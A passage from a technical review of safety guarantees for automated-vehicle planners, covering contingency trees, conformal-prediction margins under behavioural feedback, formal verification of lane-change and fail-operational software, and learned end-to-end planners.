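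With this fallback, an uncooperative driver can delay the ego vehicle but can't cause a collision by driving on. A fast filter can also check each command between planning cycles, and Zheng and colleagues expect future systems to combine the two. But if traffic is so dense that nobody leaves a sufficient gap, the ego vehicle will stop at the end of the slip road and wait. The freezing robot problem then returns, but only where moving on would mean relying on another driver to brake.

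### Behaviours that have no branch

A contingency planner guarantees safety only for the behaviours in its tree. In the cut-in example, the planner prepared for a car that stays in its lane and for one that cuts in at constant speed. If the car instead cuts in at two seconds and immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the ego vehicle hits it 0.7 seconds later at a relative speed of about 9 m/s, even with full braking.

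The planner could add this behaviour as a third branch, but the ego vehicle would then have to brake at about 3.8 m/s² in the trunk instead of 1 m/s². It would slow to 17.4 m/s within two seconds every time it came up behind a slower car in the next lane, whether or not that car moved over. As the tree covers more behaviours, the planner drives more like one that uses a single trajectory for all of them.

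The number of branches also grows quickly with the number of road users. Five neighbours with three possible behaviours each can combine in 243 ways. Planners discard most of these combinations to plan fast enough for the traffic, and Zheng and colleagues note that this may remove a critical one. A reachable set avoids listing behaviours one by one, but Yang and colleagues' set covers only movements within the learned accelerations, and Nyberg and colleagues' set covers only lawful movements.

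Zheng and colleagues describe a system that uses a language model to detect unfamiliar hazards. When a quick test finds something unusual, a slower model decides what to do while a branching planner keeps several fallback trajectories feasible. Researchers have tested the system in a driving simulator and on small drones. The planner can ensure that a fallback is available while the language model works, but there is no proof that the quick test will notice the hazard or that the slower model will choose the right fallback.

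## Guarantees stated as probabilities

Designers can decide how often a plan may fail instead of listing the behaviours it must handle. A chance constraint requires the plan to avoid a collision with probability at least 1 − α, rather than with certainty, where α is a risk that the designers choose.

### The constraint on a plan

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, write the constraint as

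P{H(x, y) ≤ 0} ≥ 1 − α

where x is the ego vehicle's trajectory and y contains the trajectories of the others. H compares the required clearance with the actual distance throughout the plan. If the car must stay 0.8 m from a pedestrian, H is 0.8 m minus the smallest distance between them, so a positive H means that the car came too close. With α = 0.05, this may happen in up to 5 per cent of cases.

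To check the constraint directly, the planner would need to know how likely every movement is. Many planners assume that prediction errors follow a convenient distribution, such as the normal. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2025) note in *Time-aware Motion Planning in Dynamic Environments with Conformal Prediction* that the resulting guarantees typically depend on such strong assumptions. If errors in a pedestrian's predicted position along the pavement have a standard deviation of 0.5 m, a normal distribution puts the probability of an error above 3 m at about two in a billion, but a pedestrian who turns back for a dropped glove can easily cause an error that large.

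### Turning past errors into a margin

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that turns past prediction errors into a region containing the truth with a chosen probability, whatever distribution the errors follow. For a planner, it works like this:

1. Take any predictor, such as a neural network that forecasts a pedestrian's path over the next five seconds.
2. Record N real trajectories that the predictor did not see in training.
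3. For each one, find the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions at any moment.
4. Sort these N errors from smallest to largest and select number k = ⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
5. Use the selected error, q, as a safety margin. At every moment, the car must keep its required clearance plus q from the predicted position.

With N = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the margin is the 95th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 m and the required clearance is 0.8 m, the car must plan to stay at least 2 m from the pedestrian's predicted position.

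If the next pedestrian is like the 99 recorded ones, the next error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 95 per cent chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case it is no larger than q. This holds even if the predictor is poor, though its larger errors widen the margin. Each error is the largest over a whole trajectory, so the 95 per cent applies to the full five seconds.

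The same method can cover the automated vehicle's deviations from its own plan. *Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) calibrates the difference between a simplified model's trajectories and the real ones, then tightens the plan's constraints by that amount. Engineers also use conformal thresholds in monitors built on vision-language models.

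### Why very small risks need so much data

If k is larger than N, there is no error to select. In that case the margin is infinite, as Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, state in their definition. A finite margin requires (N + 1)(1 − α) ≤ N, which simplifies to

N ≥ 1/α − 1

A guarantee at 5 per cent risk requires at least 19 trajectories, and one at a risk of one in a billion requires at least 999,999,999. With only the minimum number of trajectories, the margin is the largest error in the collection. A single tracking fault that puts a pedestrian on the wrong side of the street could therefore determine how far the car stays from everyone.

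A billion five-second recordings would last about 158 years end to end. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night could collect them in two months, which is feasible for a large company. Engineers could reuse the recordings with a new predictor by recalculating the errors, but they could not safely do so with a new planner, because people may behave differently around it. Counting miles to demonstrate a low crash rate has a similar problem.

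### Risk per step, per manoeuvre and per hour

A 5 per cent risk is hard to interpret without knowing whether it applies to one time step or a whole manoeuvre. Liang and colleagues show that if each time step carries a risk of α, the risk over k steps can reach kα. A five-second manoeuvre with ten steps per second has 50 steps, so a risk of 0.1 per cent per step allows a risk of up to 5 per cent for the manoeuvre.

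An hour contains 720 such manoeuvres. If a pedestrian is always nearby and the risk per manoeuvre, α, is 5 per cent, pedestrians may leave the margin 36 times an hour on average. Reducing this to once in a million hours would require an α of about 1.4 in a billion, and therefore about 720 million recordings.

Most of these departures would not cause a collision. For a collision to happen, the pedestrian would have to move towards the car while it was passing close to the edge of the margin, and the car can replan. The collision risk is therefore much lower than α, but the theorem gives no figure for it.

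### Average coverage and the case that matters

The 95 per cent is an average over all the sets of recordings that engineers might have collected. One set of 99 recordings may contain unusually predictable people. About one set in 20 gives a margin that covers less than 91 per cent of new trajectories.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues correct for this by selecting a larger error. With 1,000 recordings, a 90 per cent target and 95 per cent confidence in the recordings, they use the 939th smallest error instead of the 901st that the basic formula would select. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses a correction that needs less data when α is small, but a one-in-a-billion target at the same confidence would still require about three billion recordings.

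A more serious limitation is that the coverage is an average over people and situations. Suppose that 96 per cent of pedestrians outside a school walk steadily and 4 per cent dash into the road. A margin that covers every walker but no runner meets a 95 per cent target, yet it fails for the children the car is most likely to hit. Engineers could calibrate a separate margin for runners from at least 19 recordings of them, but to use it, the car would have to recognise which children will run before they start.

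### How a new plan invalidates old recordings

The proof assumes that the next pedestrian is like the recorded ones. More exactly, it assumes that the N + 1 trajectories are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability. Independent samples from one unchanging distribution meet this condition.

A probabilistic guarantee based on recorded traffic can fail on the road because people react to the car. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues point out that recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car do not represent pedestrians facing a car that accelerates. A wider margin can also lead more drivers to cut in. The margin determines the car's plan, which influences how people behave and therefore what margin is needed. Binny and Dixit call the resulting change in behaviour an endogenous distribution shift.

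How much this matters depends on the traffic. *INTERACT* (2026) describes a planner that predicts how others will respond to each candidate plan. The planner ranked first on the driving benchmarks with the most interaction but second on two that were more ordinary. Simple fixed predictions can work well where people hardly react to the car.

A planner can also adjust its margin during the drive, widening it after a miss and narrowing it after a run of successes. *CoCoNav* (2026) does this for a robot in crowds. Its bound limits only the long-run share of misses, so a car that spends 5 per cent of its time at junctions could miss every time there and still meet a 5 per cent limit.

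### Recalibrating in small steps

Two papers from November 2025 deal with the circular dependence by repeatedly driving, recording and recalibrating. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues provide a guarantee for every round. They assume that the first margin, r₀, is already safe, and that a limited change in the car's plan causes only a limited change in how other people move.

In each round, the car carries out its plan many times, and the software computes the conformal margin q from the recordings. That margin is valid for the plan the car has just used. The next plan may change people's behaviour, so the next margin r′ must satisfy

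r′ ≥ q + κ·|r′ − r|

where r is the current margin. The constant κ limits how far people's movements can shift for each metre of change in the margin. It is the product of two sensitivities, one of the plan to the margin and one of other people to the plan. If q is smaller than r, the smallest solution is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ)

In a simulation of one drone flying among five others, the first margin was 8 m, q was 1.31 m and κ was 0.6. The next margin was therefore (1.31 + 0.6 × 8)/1.6 = 3.82 m. By the fifth update it had shrunk to about 1 m.

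The method requires κ to be below 1. Otherwise, widening the margin by a metre could shift people's movements by a metre or more, and no margin would be wide enough. The proof that the margins settle requires κ to be below 1/3, though the drones' margin settled with a κ of 0.6.

In the other simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, and the researchers deliberately used a predictor that ignored this reaction. Each round consisted of 1,000 five-second runs, with a target of 90 per cent coverage, meaning how often the pedestrian stayed within the margin. The margin shrank to about 0.78 m, and coverage stayed at the target throughout. When the researchers recalibrated without allowing for the reaction, coverage fell almost to zero in the early rounds. Margins of 0.54 m based on a single calibration also had almost no coverage. Many of these misses were probably harmless, since the pedestrian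 was moving away from the car.

The drone results are weaker evidence for the correction. No method had a collision, including those that ignored the reaction, because the other drones had learned to avoid collisions and barely changed their behaviour. The researchers also used the largest of five separate margins for all five drones. This guarantees 90 per cent coverage for each drone but only 50 per cent for all five together, because the five 10 per cent risks could add up. Measured coverage nevertheless stayed above 90 per cent.

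The plan is a fixed sequence of commands, which the car must repeat hundreds of times in the same situation before each update. This is easy in a simulator but impractical on a real street, where no two encounters are the same.

### A guarantee that holds only at the end

Binny and Dixit start with a margin of zero and recalibrate it until it stops changing. This process converges if the combined sensitivity of the calibration and of everyone's behaviour is below 1, which they assume. Their guarantee applies only after convergence.

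In the simulations, vehicles crossed a circle about 10 m wide. With two vehicles, only the ego vehicle used a margin, and up to 15 per cent of positions could fall outside it. With three vehicles, all used margins, and the limit was 10 per cent. A run succeeded if the ego vehicle reached its goal within 30 seconds and no vehicles collided.

| Vehicles | Method | Positions outside the margin | Collisions | Successful runs |
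|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | No margin | – | 43% | 57% |
| Two | One calibration | 0.3% | 0% | 90.5% |
| Two | Repeated calibration | 12.4% | 0.5% | 96.5% |
| Two | Repeated calibration and retraining | 4.1% | 1.5% | 97% |
| Three | No margin | – | 35.2% | 24.5% |
| Three | One calibration | 40.4% | 2.3% | 88.5% |
| Three | Repeated calibration | 11.0% | 1.0% | 87.5% |
| Three | Repeated calibration and retraining | 7.1% | 0% | 97% |

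A single calibration made the ego vehicle too cautious with two vehicles, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, it made the margins far too small. An engineer therefore can't assume that ignoring people's reactions errs on the safe side.

Repeated calibration brought coverage much closer to the target, though coverage still narrowly missed it with three vehicles. The margins also started changing again when the researchers ran more rounds, so the process had not reached a stable solution. The table also uses a more lenient measure than the theorem. It counts single positions, while the theorem limits the share of runs in which any position falls outside.

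In November 2026, Cherenson and Panagou took the approach that gives a guarantee after every update and extended it to teams of ground and aerial robots. In a simulated formation flight, coverage fell below its 90 per cent target when they left out the correction for changed behaviour, and fewer robots avoided the obstacles. Their robots share data and run known software, so their reactions are far easier to bound than those of other road users.

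### When the sensitivity is unknown or large

Nobody knows κ for real pedestrians. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues derive an upper bound on how strongly people react to the plan, but it grows exponentially with the length of the plan. For their simulated pedestrian, assuming that the car stays at least 0.8 m away, the bound is about 190. This would allow a 1 m/s change in the car's velocity to change the pedestrian's position by 190 m within five seconds. In the simulation, the reaction could never change it by more than 10 m. With a bound of 190, κ stays below 1 only if the car changes its velocity by less than about 5 mm/s for each metre of margin.

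The researchers therefore suggest estimating the sensitivities from trial runs with different margins, although this reduces confidence in the guarantee somewhat. On a road, such trials would mean experimenting on the public. If the estimate is too low, engineers find out only from the next batch of recordings, after the car has driven with too small a margin.

There may also be no finite constant to estimate. A pedestrian at the kerb either steps out or waits, and a tiny change in the car's speed can change which they do. At a walking speed of 1.4 m/s, the two choices lead to positions 7 m apart after five seconds. Binny and Dixit's assumption is less affected by this because it concerns the distribution of behaviour as a whole, and the change in speed may alter few people's decisions. But if the share who step out rises from 4 to 6 per cent, a 95 per cent margin can jump by several metres.

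More data does not always help. Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026), in *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium*, study predictors that change the behaviour they predict, with lending as their main example. They use a sensitivity L, defined differently from κ. They prove that if L is 1 or more, no method with a finite amount of data can guarantee useful coverage in every such environment. Below 1, the amount of data needed grows as 1/(1 − L)², so it is four times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, and 100 times as much at L = 0.9. Particular environments may need less than this worst case. When feedback is strong, they advise reducing the sensitivity instead of collecting more data. For a planner, that would mean changing its behaviour only slightly when the margin changes.

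### When the surroundings change

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the car, such as fog or heavier traffic. In *When Environments Shift* (February 2026), Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues let the planner adapt by measuring a feature of its surroundings, such as traffic density. A generative model then produces synthetic prediction errors for the measured value. The planner calibrates its margin on these errors and adds an allowance for how they differ from real ones.

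The test used a simulated two-lane corridor with two other moving agents and a 90 per cent target. The measured feature was the agents' sideways speed. Across ten environments, the planner with the extra allowance met the target and had almost no safety violations. Without the allowance, the planner sometimes violated the safety constraint when it followed one fixed plan, even with synthetic errors made for the right environment. Frequent replanning prevented many collisions even where coverage was poor.

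With 500 to 1,000 synthetic errors, each planning step took less than half a second. The simulated car's time step was an eighth of a second, so a real car might need faster software. Synthetic errors are otherwise easy to produce, and a billion of them would allow a very small α. To trust that α, engineers would need to know how well the model reproduces events that almost never appear in the far fewer real trajectories it learns from.

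The size of the allowance has to come from real data. In an unfamiliar environment, Rahaman and colleagues estimate it from the most similar environments they have recorded. According to *Conformal Policy Control* (2026), differences between environments are hard to measure, which is a major obstacle to using these corrections in practice. Rahaman and colleagues leave changes caused by the ego vehicle to future work, so their guarantee does not cover the circular dependence in the November papers.

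### What a planner can claim

Only a narrow claim would be accurate for the simulated car and pedestrian. The recordings give 95 per cent confidence that a pedestrian from the same population who meets this car on this path has at least a 90 per cent probability of staying within 0.78 m of the prediction for five seconds. If the pedestrian does so, the car keeps its clearance of 0.8 m. The claim also requires the pedestrian's reaction to stay within the assumed limit and both positions to be measured correctly.

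The theorem applies only if the planner can find a plan that respects the margin. In a narrow street there may be no such plan, and the theorem does not specify what the car should do then. A system that allows a 10 per cent failure rate per manoeuvre needs some other protection against collisions.

The car could normally follow a plan that avoids the conformal margin and switch to a fail-safe trajectory if the pedestrian left that margin. The value of α would then affect how often the car has to brake unexpectedly, and the guarantee against collisions would depend on the assumptions behind the fail-safe trajectory.

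## Proving planning software correct before it drives

The guarantees so far apply to rules and methods, but a car runs a program. Even a program with a formal guarantee can contain an error, as Koschi and colleagues found with a cruise control. Engineers use formal verification to search for such errors mathematically. They describe the software and its surroundings as a model and state a property the software must have. A computer then helps them prove that the model always has this property, or finds a case in which it doesn't.

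### Events that software cannot prevent

Supervisory control theory describes a system as sequences of events, without distances or speeds. A supervisor restricts what the system, known as the plant, may do. It can forbid controllable events, such as starting a lane change, but not uncontrollable ones, such as another car moving into the gap. In this theory, a specification is controllable if it never requires the supervisor to prevent an uncontrollable event. Keiren and Reniers (2025), in *A Formal Comparison of Controllability Definitions for Deterministic and Nondeterministic Automata*, write the condition as

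L(S)Σ_u ∩ L(P) ⊆ L(S)

L(P) is the set of event sequences that the plant can produce, L(S) is the set of sequences that the supervisor allows, and Σ_u is the set of uncontrollable events. L(S)Σ_u contains each allowed sequence followed by one uncontrollable event. If the plant can produce one of these longer sequences, the supervisor must allow it.

A plant with four states shows how a sensible rule can fail this test:

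| State | Situation | If the ego vehicle starts a lane change | If another car enters the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In its lane, gap free | Goes to 2 | Goes to 1 |
| 1 | In its lane, gap taken | Goes to 3 | – |
| 2 | Changing lanes, gap free | – | Goes to 3 |
| 3 | Changing lanes, gap taken | – | – |

The specification is that the system never reaches state 3. It is not controllable, because the supervisor would have to prevent the other car from moving. If the supervisor only forbids a lane change when the gap is already taken, it allows "start" from state 0. The plant can then continue with "enter", which leads to state 3.

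An algorithm can repair the supervisor by removing state 3, then repeatedly removing every state from which an uncontrollable event leads to a removed state. This resembles the backward computation in Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. Here the algorithm also removes state 2, so the car is safe but never changes lanes. A designer could instead add an "abort" event that takes the car from state 3 back to state 1, and permit state 3 as long as the car aborts next. This model can't show whether the car has enough time and room to abort.

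Keiren and Reniers compare ten definitions of controllability from the literature. Several no longer ensure the condition above when the same event can lead to different states, so whether a supervisor counts as controllable depends on the definition used.

### A lane change to the wrong side

*Application of formal verification to the lane change module* (Zita, Mohajerani and Fabian, 2017) describes how researchers in Gothenburg applied this theory to a lane-change module that the company Zenuity was developing. They translated the module by hand into a state machine with variables, and a program called Supremica found several errors in the model. They then wrote tests that triggered the same behaviour in the actual code, and their corrections removed some of the errors.

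One error could have caused a crash. In some circumstances, the car could signal right, wait until the right lane was clear, and then move left.

Krook, Zita and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling and Synthesis of the Lane Change Function of an Autonomous Vehicle*, tried to repair this error automatically after failing to find a good fix by hand. The faulty part, 223 lines of MATLAB code, tracked the stages of a lane change. In each cycle, the planner requested a left change, a right change or no change, and the code stored a direction. The specification allowed the request and the stored direction to differ for at most one cycle.

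Together, the model and the specification had 923,854 states. In about ten seconds, Supremica removed the 406,684 that led to a violation. The result was correct by construction, but so large that nobody could tell what useful behaviour the car had lost. It might no longer have been able to turn left, for example.

Another algorithm expressed the same result as conditions on individual events, which revealed the problem. The supervisor met the specification by forbidding the planner to make certain requests. But the lane-change code has to accept whatever the planner requests, so these requests should have been marked as uncontrollable events. Once the researchers marked them that way, no supervisor existed. They eventually found a fix by hand in a reduced version of the model, by changing two conditions to compare the request with the stored direction.

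*Verification of Decision Making Software in an Autonomous Vehicle* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2019) compares three verification tools on the same module. The car was required to always change lanes to the side it had indicated. Supremica searched a model with 1,522,117 reachable states in less than a second and found a violation after 43 events. A translation into TLA+, a language for specifying systems, took 250 lines and showed the error in a five-step trace.

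The third tool, SPARK, checks source code against contracts, which state what must be true before and after each part of the program runs. The researchers rewrote the module in SPARK's language and added contracts. The tool proved most of them but not the one about the indicated side. The code was in fact wrong, but SPARK couldn't determine whether the proof failed for that reason or because the other contracts were too weak.

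Engineers can easily confirm an error found in a model by running the real code with the same inputs. A proof that the model has no errors is harder to apply to the car, because a mistake in translating between the code and the model by hand could hide a fault. These models also cover only the logic of a lane change. Selvaraj and colleagues point out that the path planner, the controller and the sensors matter just as much, but involve continuous movement and probabilities that such models may not capture.

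### Proving the following distance

*Slow Down, Move Over* uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover that can handle continuous movement, to prove the RSS rule for following another car. The model is a loop that can repeat any number of times. In each pass, each car takes any acceleration within the limits that RSS sets for the current gap, then moves for no longer than the response time. A single proof therefore covers every controller that stays within these limits, whatever the parameter values.

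The proof depends on finding an invariant, a statement that remains true after every pass through the loop. With x₁ and v₁ for the position and speed of the rear car, and x₂ and v₂ for those of the front car, it is

x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ + v₁²/(2·b_min) ≤ x₂ + v₂²/(2·b_max)

The loop invariant is that the rear car is behind the front car and would still be behind it if the rear car braked at b_min while the front car braked at b_max. The proof has to show that this condition is true at the start, rules out a collision, and stays true after every pass through the loop.

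In the earlier example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and are 79.1 m apart. If both braked now, the rear car would stop after 112.5 m and the front car after 56.3 m, which is 135.4 m from the rear car's current position. The difference of 22.9 m between the two stopping points is exactly the extra distance the rear car needs if it accelerates at 2 m/s² for half a second before braking.

In principle, a computer could finish the proof from here by itself, but the formulas are too complicated for this to work in a reasonable time, so the researchers split the problem into smaller inequalities. They also proved that the RSS distance is no longer than necessary, because with any shorter gap, some permitted movements end in a collision. For two cars driving towards each other in one lane, they used a similar invariant in which both cars brake.

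The theorem has limits that are easy to miss. It requires b_min to be smaller than b_max, which excludes a car following a lorry that has weaker brakes. It also assumes exact measurements and simple equations of motion, and including tyre friction would require harder mathematics. A prover checks only the formula it is given, which may not be the one its users intended. The printed invariant has the rear car's speed in its last term, but according to the explanation beside it, this should be the front car's speed.

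The proof does not cover sideways movement. A car moving along the road must stop before it can reverse, so the researchers could treat each direction separately. But a car can drift left and then right without stopping, so the invariants don't carry over easily to sideways movement.

### From a proven rule to a running program

The RSS model permits many accelerations at each moment, but a real controller must choose one. *Slow Down, Move Over* first gives a refinement proof, which shows that a specific controller can reach only states that the general model can also reach, so the model's safety proof also applies to the controller. It then translates the controller into Python and proves that the translated program reaches no new states either.

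The translation proof assumes the computer's numbers are exact, but the usual number format can't store even 0.1 exactly. For a gap of 79.1 m, the rounding error is far smaller than a millimetre, so it hardly matters. But errors can accumulate in longer calculations, and the proof puts no limit on how large they can get.

Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues deal with rounding directly in *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*. They use Isabelle, a general-purpose theorem prover, and replace each number with a set certain to contain the true value. They prove that this works for the sines and cosines in the vehicle model and for the conversion between Isabelle's numbers and those of MATLAB, which they use to design the controllers.

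Their planner joins ready-made manoeuvres, such as a gentle or a hard left turn. A sequence of manoeuvres is safe if it meets three conditions:

- The vehicle is able to carry out each manoeuvre directly after the one before it.
- The reachable set of each manoeuvre stays clear of the unsafe area.
- All the states in which one manoeuvre can end are states from which the next one can start.

The planner receives its task as a logical formula, such as "avoid the obstacle until you reach the goal". "Avoid" needs a careful definition because the planner reasons about sets of possible positions. If half of a set overlaps the obstacle, the set is not entirely inside it, but the vehicle might still hit it. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore define avoidance to mean that the whole set lies outside the obstacle.

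They conclude that the planner's correctness depends only on whether the models of the vehicle and its environment are valid. That is far fewer assumptions than most planners rely on, but it still includes assumptions about how everyone else on the road moves. A related paper, *A Formally Verified Checker of the Safe Distance Traffic Rules* (Rizaldi and Immler, 2025), presents a program proven to decide correctly whether a car is keeping a safe distance.

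A proof also becomes outdated when programmers change the code. In *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022) reduce this problem by dividing the software in two. A nominal controller does the ordinary driving and outputs an acceleration. A small safety controller checks that acceleration and replaces it if necessary, so that the car never passes a critical position faster than a critical speed. At a red light, for example, the position is the stop line and the speed is zero.

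The proof, again in KeYmaera X, covers only the safety controller. Because the proof allows the nominal controller to request any acceleration within fixed limits, engineers can rewrite that controller, or replace it with a learned one, without repeating the proof. They have to repeat it if they change the safety controller. The researchers proved five variants and found that small changes in the decision logic could create dangerous edge cases. The proof also depends on another part of the software to supply the right critical position. If that part misses a red light, the safety controller won't stop the car for it.

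### Checking a planner while engineers write it

Engineers can also avoid outdated models by producing a new one automatically whenever the code changes. One way is to learn the model from the program's behaviour. The learning software feeds in sequences of inputs, records the outputs and builds a state machine that fits them. It then searches for sequences on which the machine and the program differ, and corrects the machine. Selvaraj and three co-authors tried this in *Automatically Learning Formal Models* (2020), an industrial case study from automated-driving development.

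This avoids translation by hand, but testing can miss a fault that appears only after an untried sequence. With three possible requests per cycle, there are about 59,000 sequences of ten cycles and 3.5 billion of twenty. A match is guaranteed only if the learning software is given the largest number of states the program could have and tests enough sequences to tell them all apart.

In *Towards Safe Autonomous Driving* (2024), König, Heinzemann and colleagues studied a planner that chose manoeuvres for automated motorway driving. It came from an alliance between Bosch and Cariad, Volkswagen's software company, and engineers were still changing it during the study. The researchers' tools extracted a model directly from more than 1,000 lines of the planner's C++ code, which decided when to move to the faster lane, in a form that a model checker could search.

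The model checker also needed a model of traffic, which the researchers set on a road with three straight lanes. Once a second, every other car could choose a new acceleration between −8 and 6 m/s² and begin or abort a lane change. The researchers excluded only movements that would make a collision unavoidable. The planner could always avoid a collision by staying in its lane and immediately braking at up to 8 m/s². Traffic therefore never forced the ego vehicle out of the controllable states, and any collision with a car in front was at least partly the planner's fault.

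The model checker found two ways the planner could cause a collision. In the first, the planner tracked only the nearest car ahead. That car pulled out of the lane and accelerated while another car, further ahead, braked hard. The planner treated the road as clearing and accelerated into the braking car. Tracking two cars ahead wouldn't solve the problem, because both could leave the lane when a third was stopped ahead of them.

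In the second, the planner looked only one lane to the side. It decided to move into an empty middle lane but waited two seconds before starting. A car from the far lane moved into the same space, and the two collided.

The researchers replayed both cases in a simulator with the full driving software and confirmed the errors. They acknowledge that ordinary testing would also have found these errors, though with considerably more effort.

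The search time depended on the number of other cars and the type of search. A bounded search covers a limited number of steps, so it can find errors but can't prove there are none. An unbounded search can do both.

| Other cars | Average time, bounded search | Average time, unbounded search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 1 minute | 30 seconds |
| 2 | about 1 minute | 1 to 7 hours |
| 3 | about 2 minutes | 16.6 hours |
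| 4 | about 2 minutes | 5.7 days |
| 10 | 19.6 minutes | – |

Bounded searches are fast enough to run on every code change with up to four other cars, but with ten they are better suited to nightly checks. The unbounded times make proof look easier than it is, because they leave out runs that the researchers stopped, some after weeks, and because every timed run ended by finding an error. The researchers did prove a corrected planner free of such collisions, but it was a simplified stand-in of about 100 lines.

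König and colleagues write that it is unclear what such a proof would mean for the real car. A simplified traffic model can't be reliable both when it reports an error and when it reports none. They prefer a model that produces too many collisions, since engineers can dismiss false ones by replaying them in the simulator. Allowing unusually rude drivers adds collisions, but assuming perfect perception hides every crash that begins with a car the sensors miss. The one-second steps are also a concern, because in the earlier example of a car closing on a lorry they reduced the calculated safe gap from 25 to 20 m.

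### Verifying the switch to a fallback

A planner's guarantee often depends on a fallback, so the software that activates the fallback needs checking too. *A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) describes a system designed to keep working after several faults. It has a main driving channel and a simpler safety channel with its own sensors. If the safety channel fails, the car drives to a repair shop. If the main channel fails, the safety channel pulls the car over. After certain further faults, the car brakes as hard as it can, using no sensors.

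The researchers modelled the components as state machines that exchange messages and checked five requirements. One was that exactly one working component is always in control. Another was that the system never reaches a deadlock, in which no component can continue.

An early version of the model met every requirement when the network could hold one or two waiting messages. With room for three, the model had 215 million states, and after more than ten days the model checker found a deadlock. Reports about a broken safety sensor had filled the network. The main computer then detected a second fault and tried to send the command to drive to a repair shop, but there was no room for it. The researchers fixed this by letting the computer receive reports while it waited to send. The final model met all five requirements. Its size is given as over a billion states in one part of the paper and more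 than two million in another.

The deadlock shows how risky it is to rely on a proof for a smaller model. The remaining assumptions are also generous. The model assumes that the system always detects faults, that the safety channel's network never fails, and that only certain combinations of faults occur. It also treats the car as safe as soon as it begins an emergency stop, although on a fast road just past a bend, stopping puts the car at risk of being hit from behind.

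Krook, Svensson and colleagues used a similar design, a supervisor that switches between planners and a safe-stop routine. They model-checked a simplified version of it, then installed the supervisor in an experimental research vehicle.

### What cheaper proofs would change

Most research still relies on model checking. Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*, reviewed 181 papers from 2007 to 2024. Of these, 130 used model checking and only 18 used theorem proving, although it has become more common in recent years. *Real-Time Model Checking for Closed-Loop Robot Reactive Planning* (2025) uses a model checker as the planner itself, choosing a robot's manoeuvres while it moves, but the method can't yet steer the robot towards a goal.

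Theorem proving is probably rarer partly because it takes so much skilled work to find the invariants, split up the arithmetic and write the contracts. AI systems that write formal proofs could take over much of this work. A proof checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so its users don't have to trust the AI system that wrote the proof. With less work to do by hand, it could become practical for engineers to prove the source code itself and to repeat the proof after every change. An AI system might also find the missing invariants for sideways movement, or the contracts that the SPARK study lacked.

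Making proofs easier to produce would not make their assumptions more accurate. If the car ahead brakes harder than the theorem assumes, the following car can still hit it, even if a computer has checked the proof. Measuring brakes, sensors and drivers would become a larger share of the work.

Someone would still have to decide what to prove. Krook and colleagues' first supervisor met its specification by forbidding the planner's requests. An AI system that wrote both the specification and the proof could produce a correct but useless theorem, and the proof checker would accept it. Engineers therefore need specifications short enough for people to read and question.

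Such a specification is hard even to write for planners based on neural networks, because no line of code corresponds to a decision such as changing lanes. König and colleagues could in principle use their tools to process a network written in C++, but they considered this infeasible because of the computing time and numerical instability. In Azaiez and colleagues' survey, 31 of the 181 papers applied formal methods to a system with at least one learned component.

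## Learned planners and the safety checks around them

A learned planner gets its behaviour mainly from a trained neural network. The network often handles perception and prediction too, turning camera images into a trajectory, and engineers call such a system end-to-end. The earliest examples turned a picture of the road directly into a steering angle. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain that most newer systems output a trajectory, which a separate controller can follow and other software can check.

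### From camera images to a trajectory

Jain, Mahindrakar and colleagues (2026) study a planner called Drive-JEPA in *Seeing Is Not Steering*. It converts the current and previous front-camera images into numerical features and uses them to refine 32 candidate paths. Each path covers four seconds, with eight positions half a second apart. The network also scores every path, and the car follows the highest-scoring one. Other planners first combine images from several cameras into a view from above, with lanes and road users marked.

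A vision-language-action planner adds a language model. For example, Nvidia's open 10-billion-parameter model, Alpamayo 1.5, first writes a short justification, such as "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red". It then outputs a trajectory for the next 6.4 seconds (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026, *Drive the Thoughts*).

Most of these planners learn by imitation. Engineers train the network on recordings of human driving until its trajectories resemble the human ones. But the recordings mostly show cars where a good driver would put them. If the network lets the car drift half a metre, the next images look less like its training data, its next error may be larger, and the errors can build up into a collision.

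Published research does not establish how many vehicles on public roads plan this way. Yu and colleagues describe the industry as moving towards end-to-end models. Waymo has published one, EMMA, which outputs its trajectory as text, but Guan and colleagues list only offline evidence for it. They add that companies with driverless vehicles may use such components without publishing their designs.

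### Why the earlier proofs do not transfer

The proof of the RSS following distance takes the positions and speeds of two cars as given. A network that drives from camera images receives pixel values instead, 921,600 of them for a colour image of 640 by 480 pixels. To prove that such a network keeps its distance from pedestrians, engineers would first have to define mathematically which images contain a pedestrian, and that definition would already solve much of the perception problem.

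A network also has no readable rule to correct. The researchers in Gothenburg repaired a lane-change module by changing two conditions in its code, but in a network the decision to change lanes depends on a huge number of parameters learned from training data. Retraining can change all of them, so a proof about the old network would not cover the new one.

### What network verification has achieved

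Engineers can still prove narrower properties. The usual method, bound propagation, takes a range of inputs and calculates, layer by layer, a range that must contain the output. For example, if one artificial neuron computes max(0, 2x − 1) and x lies between 0 and 1, its output must also lie between 0 and 1.

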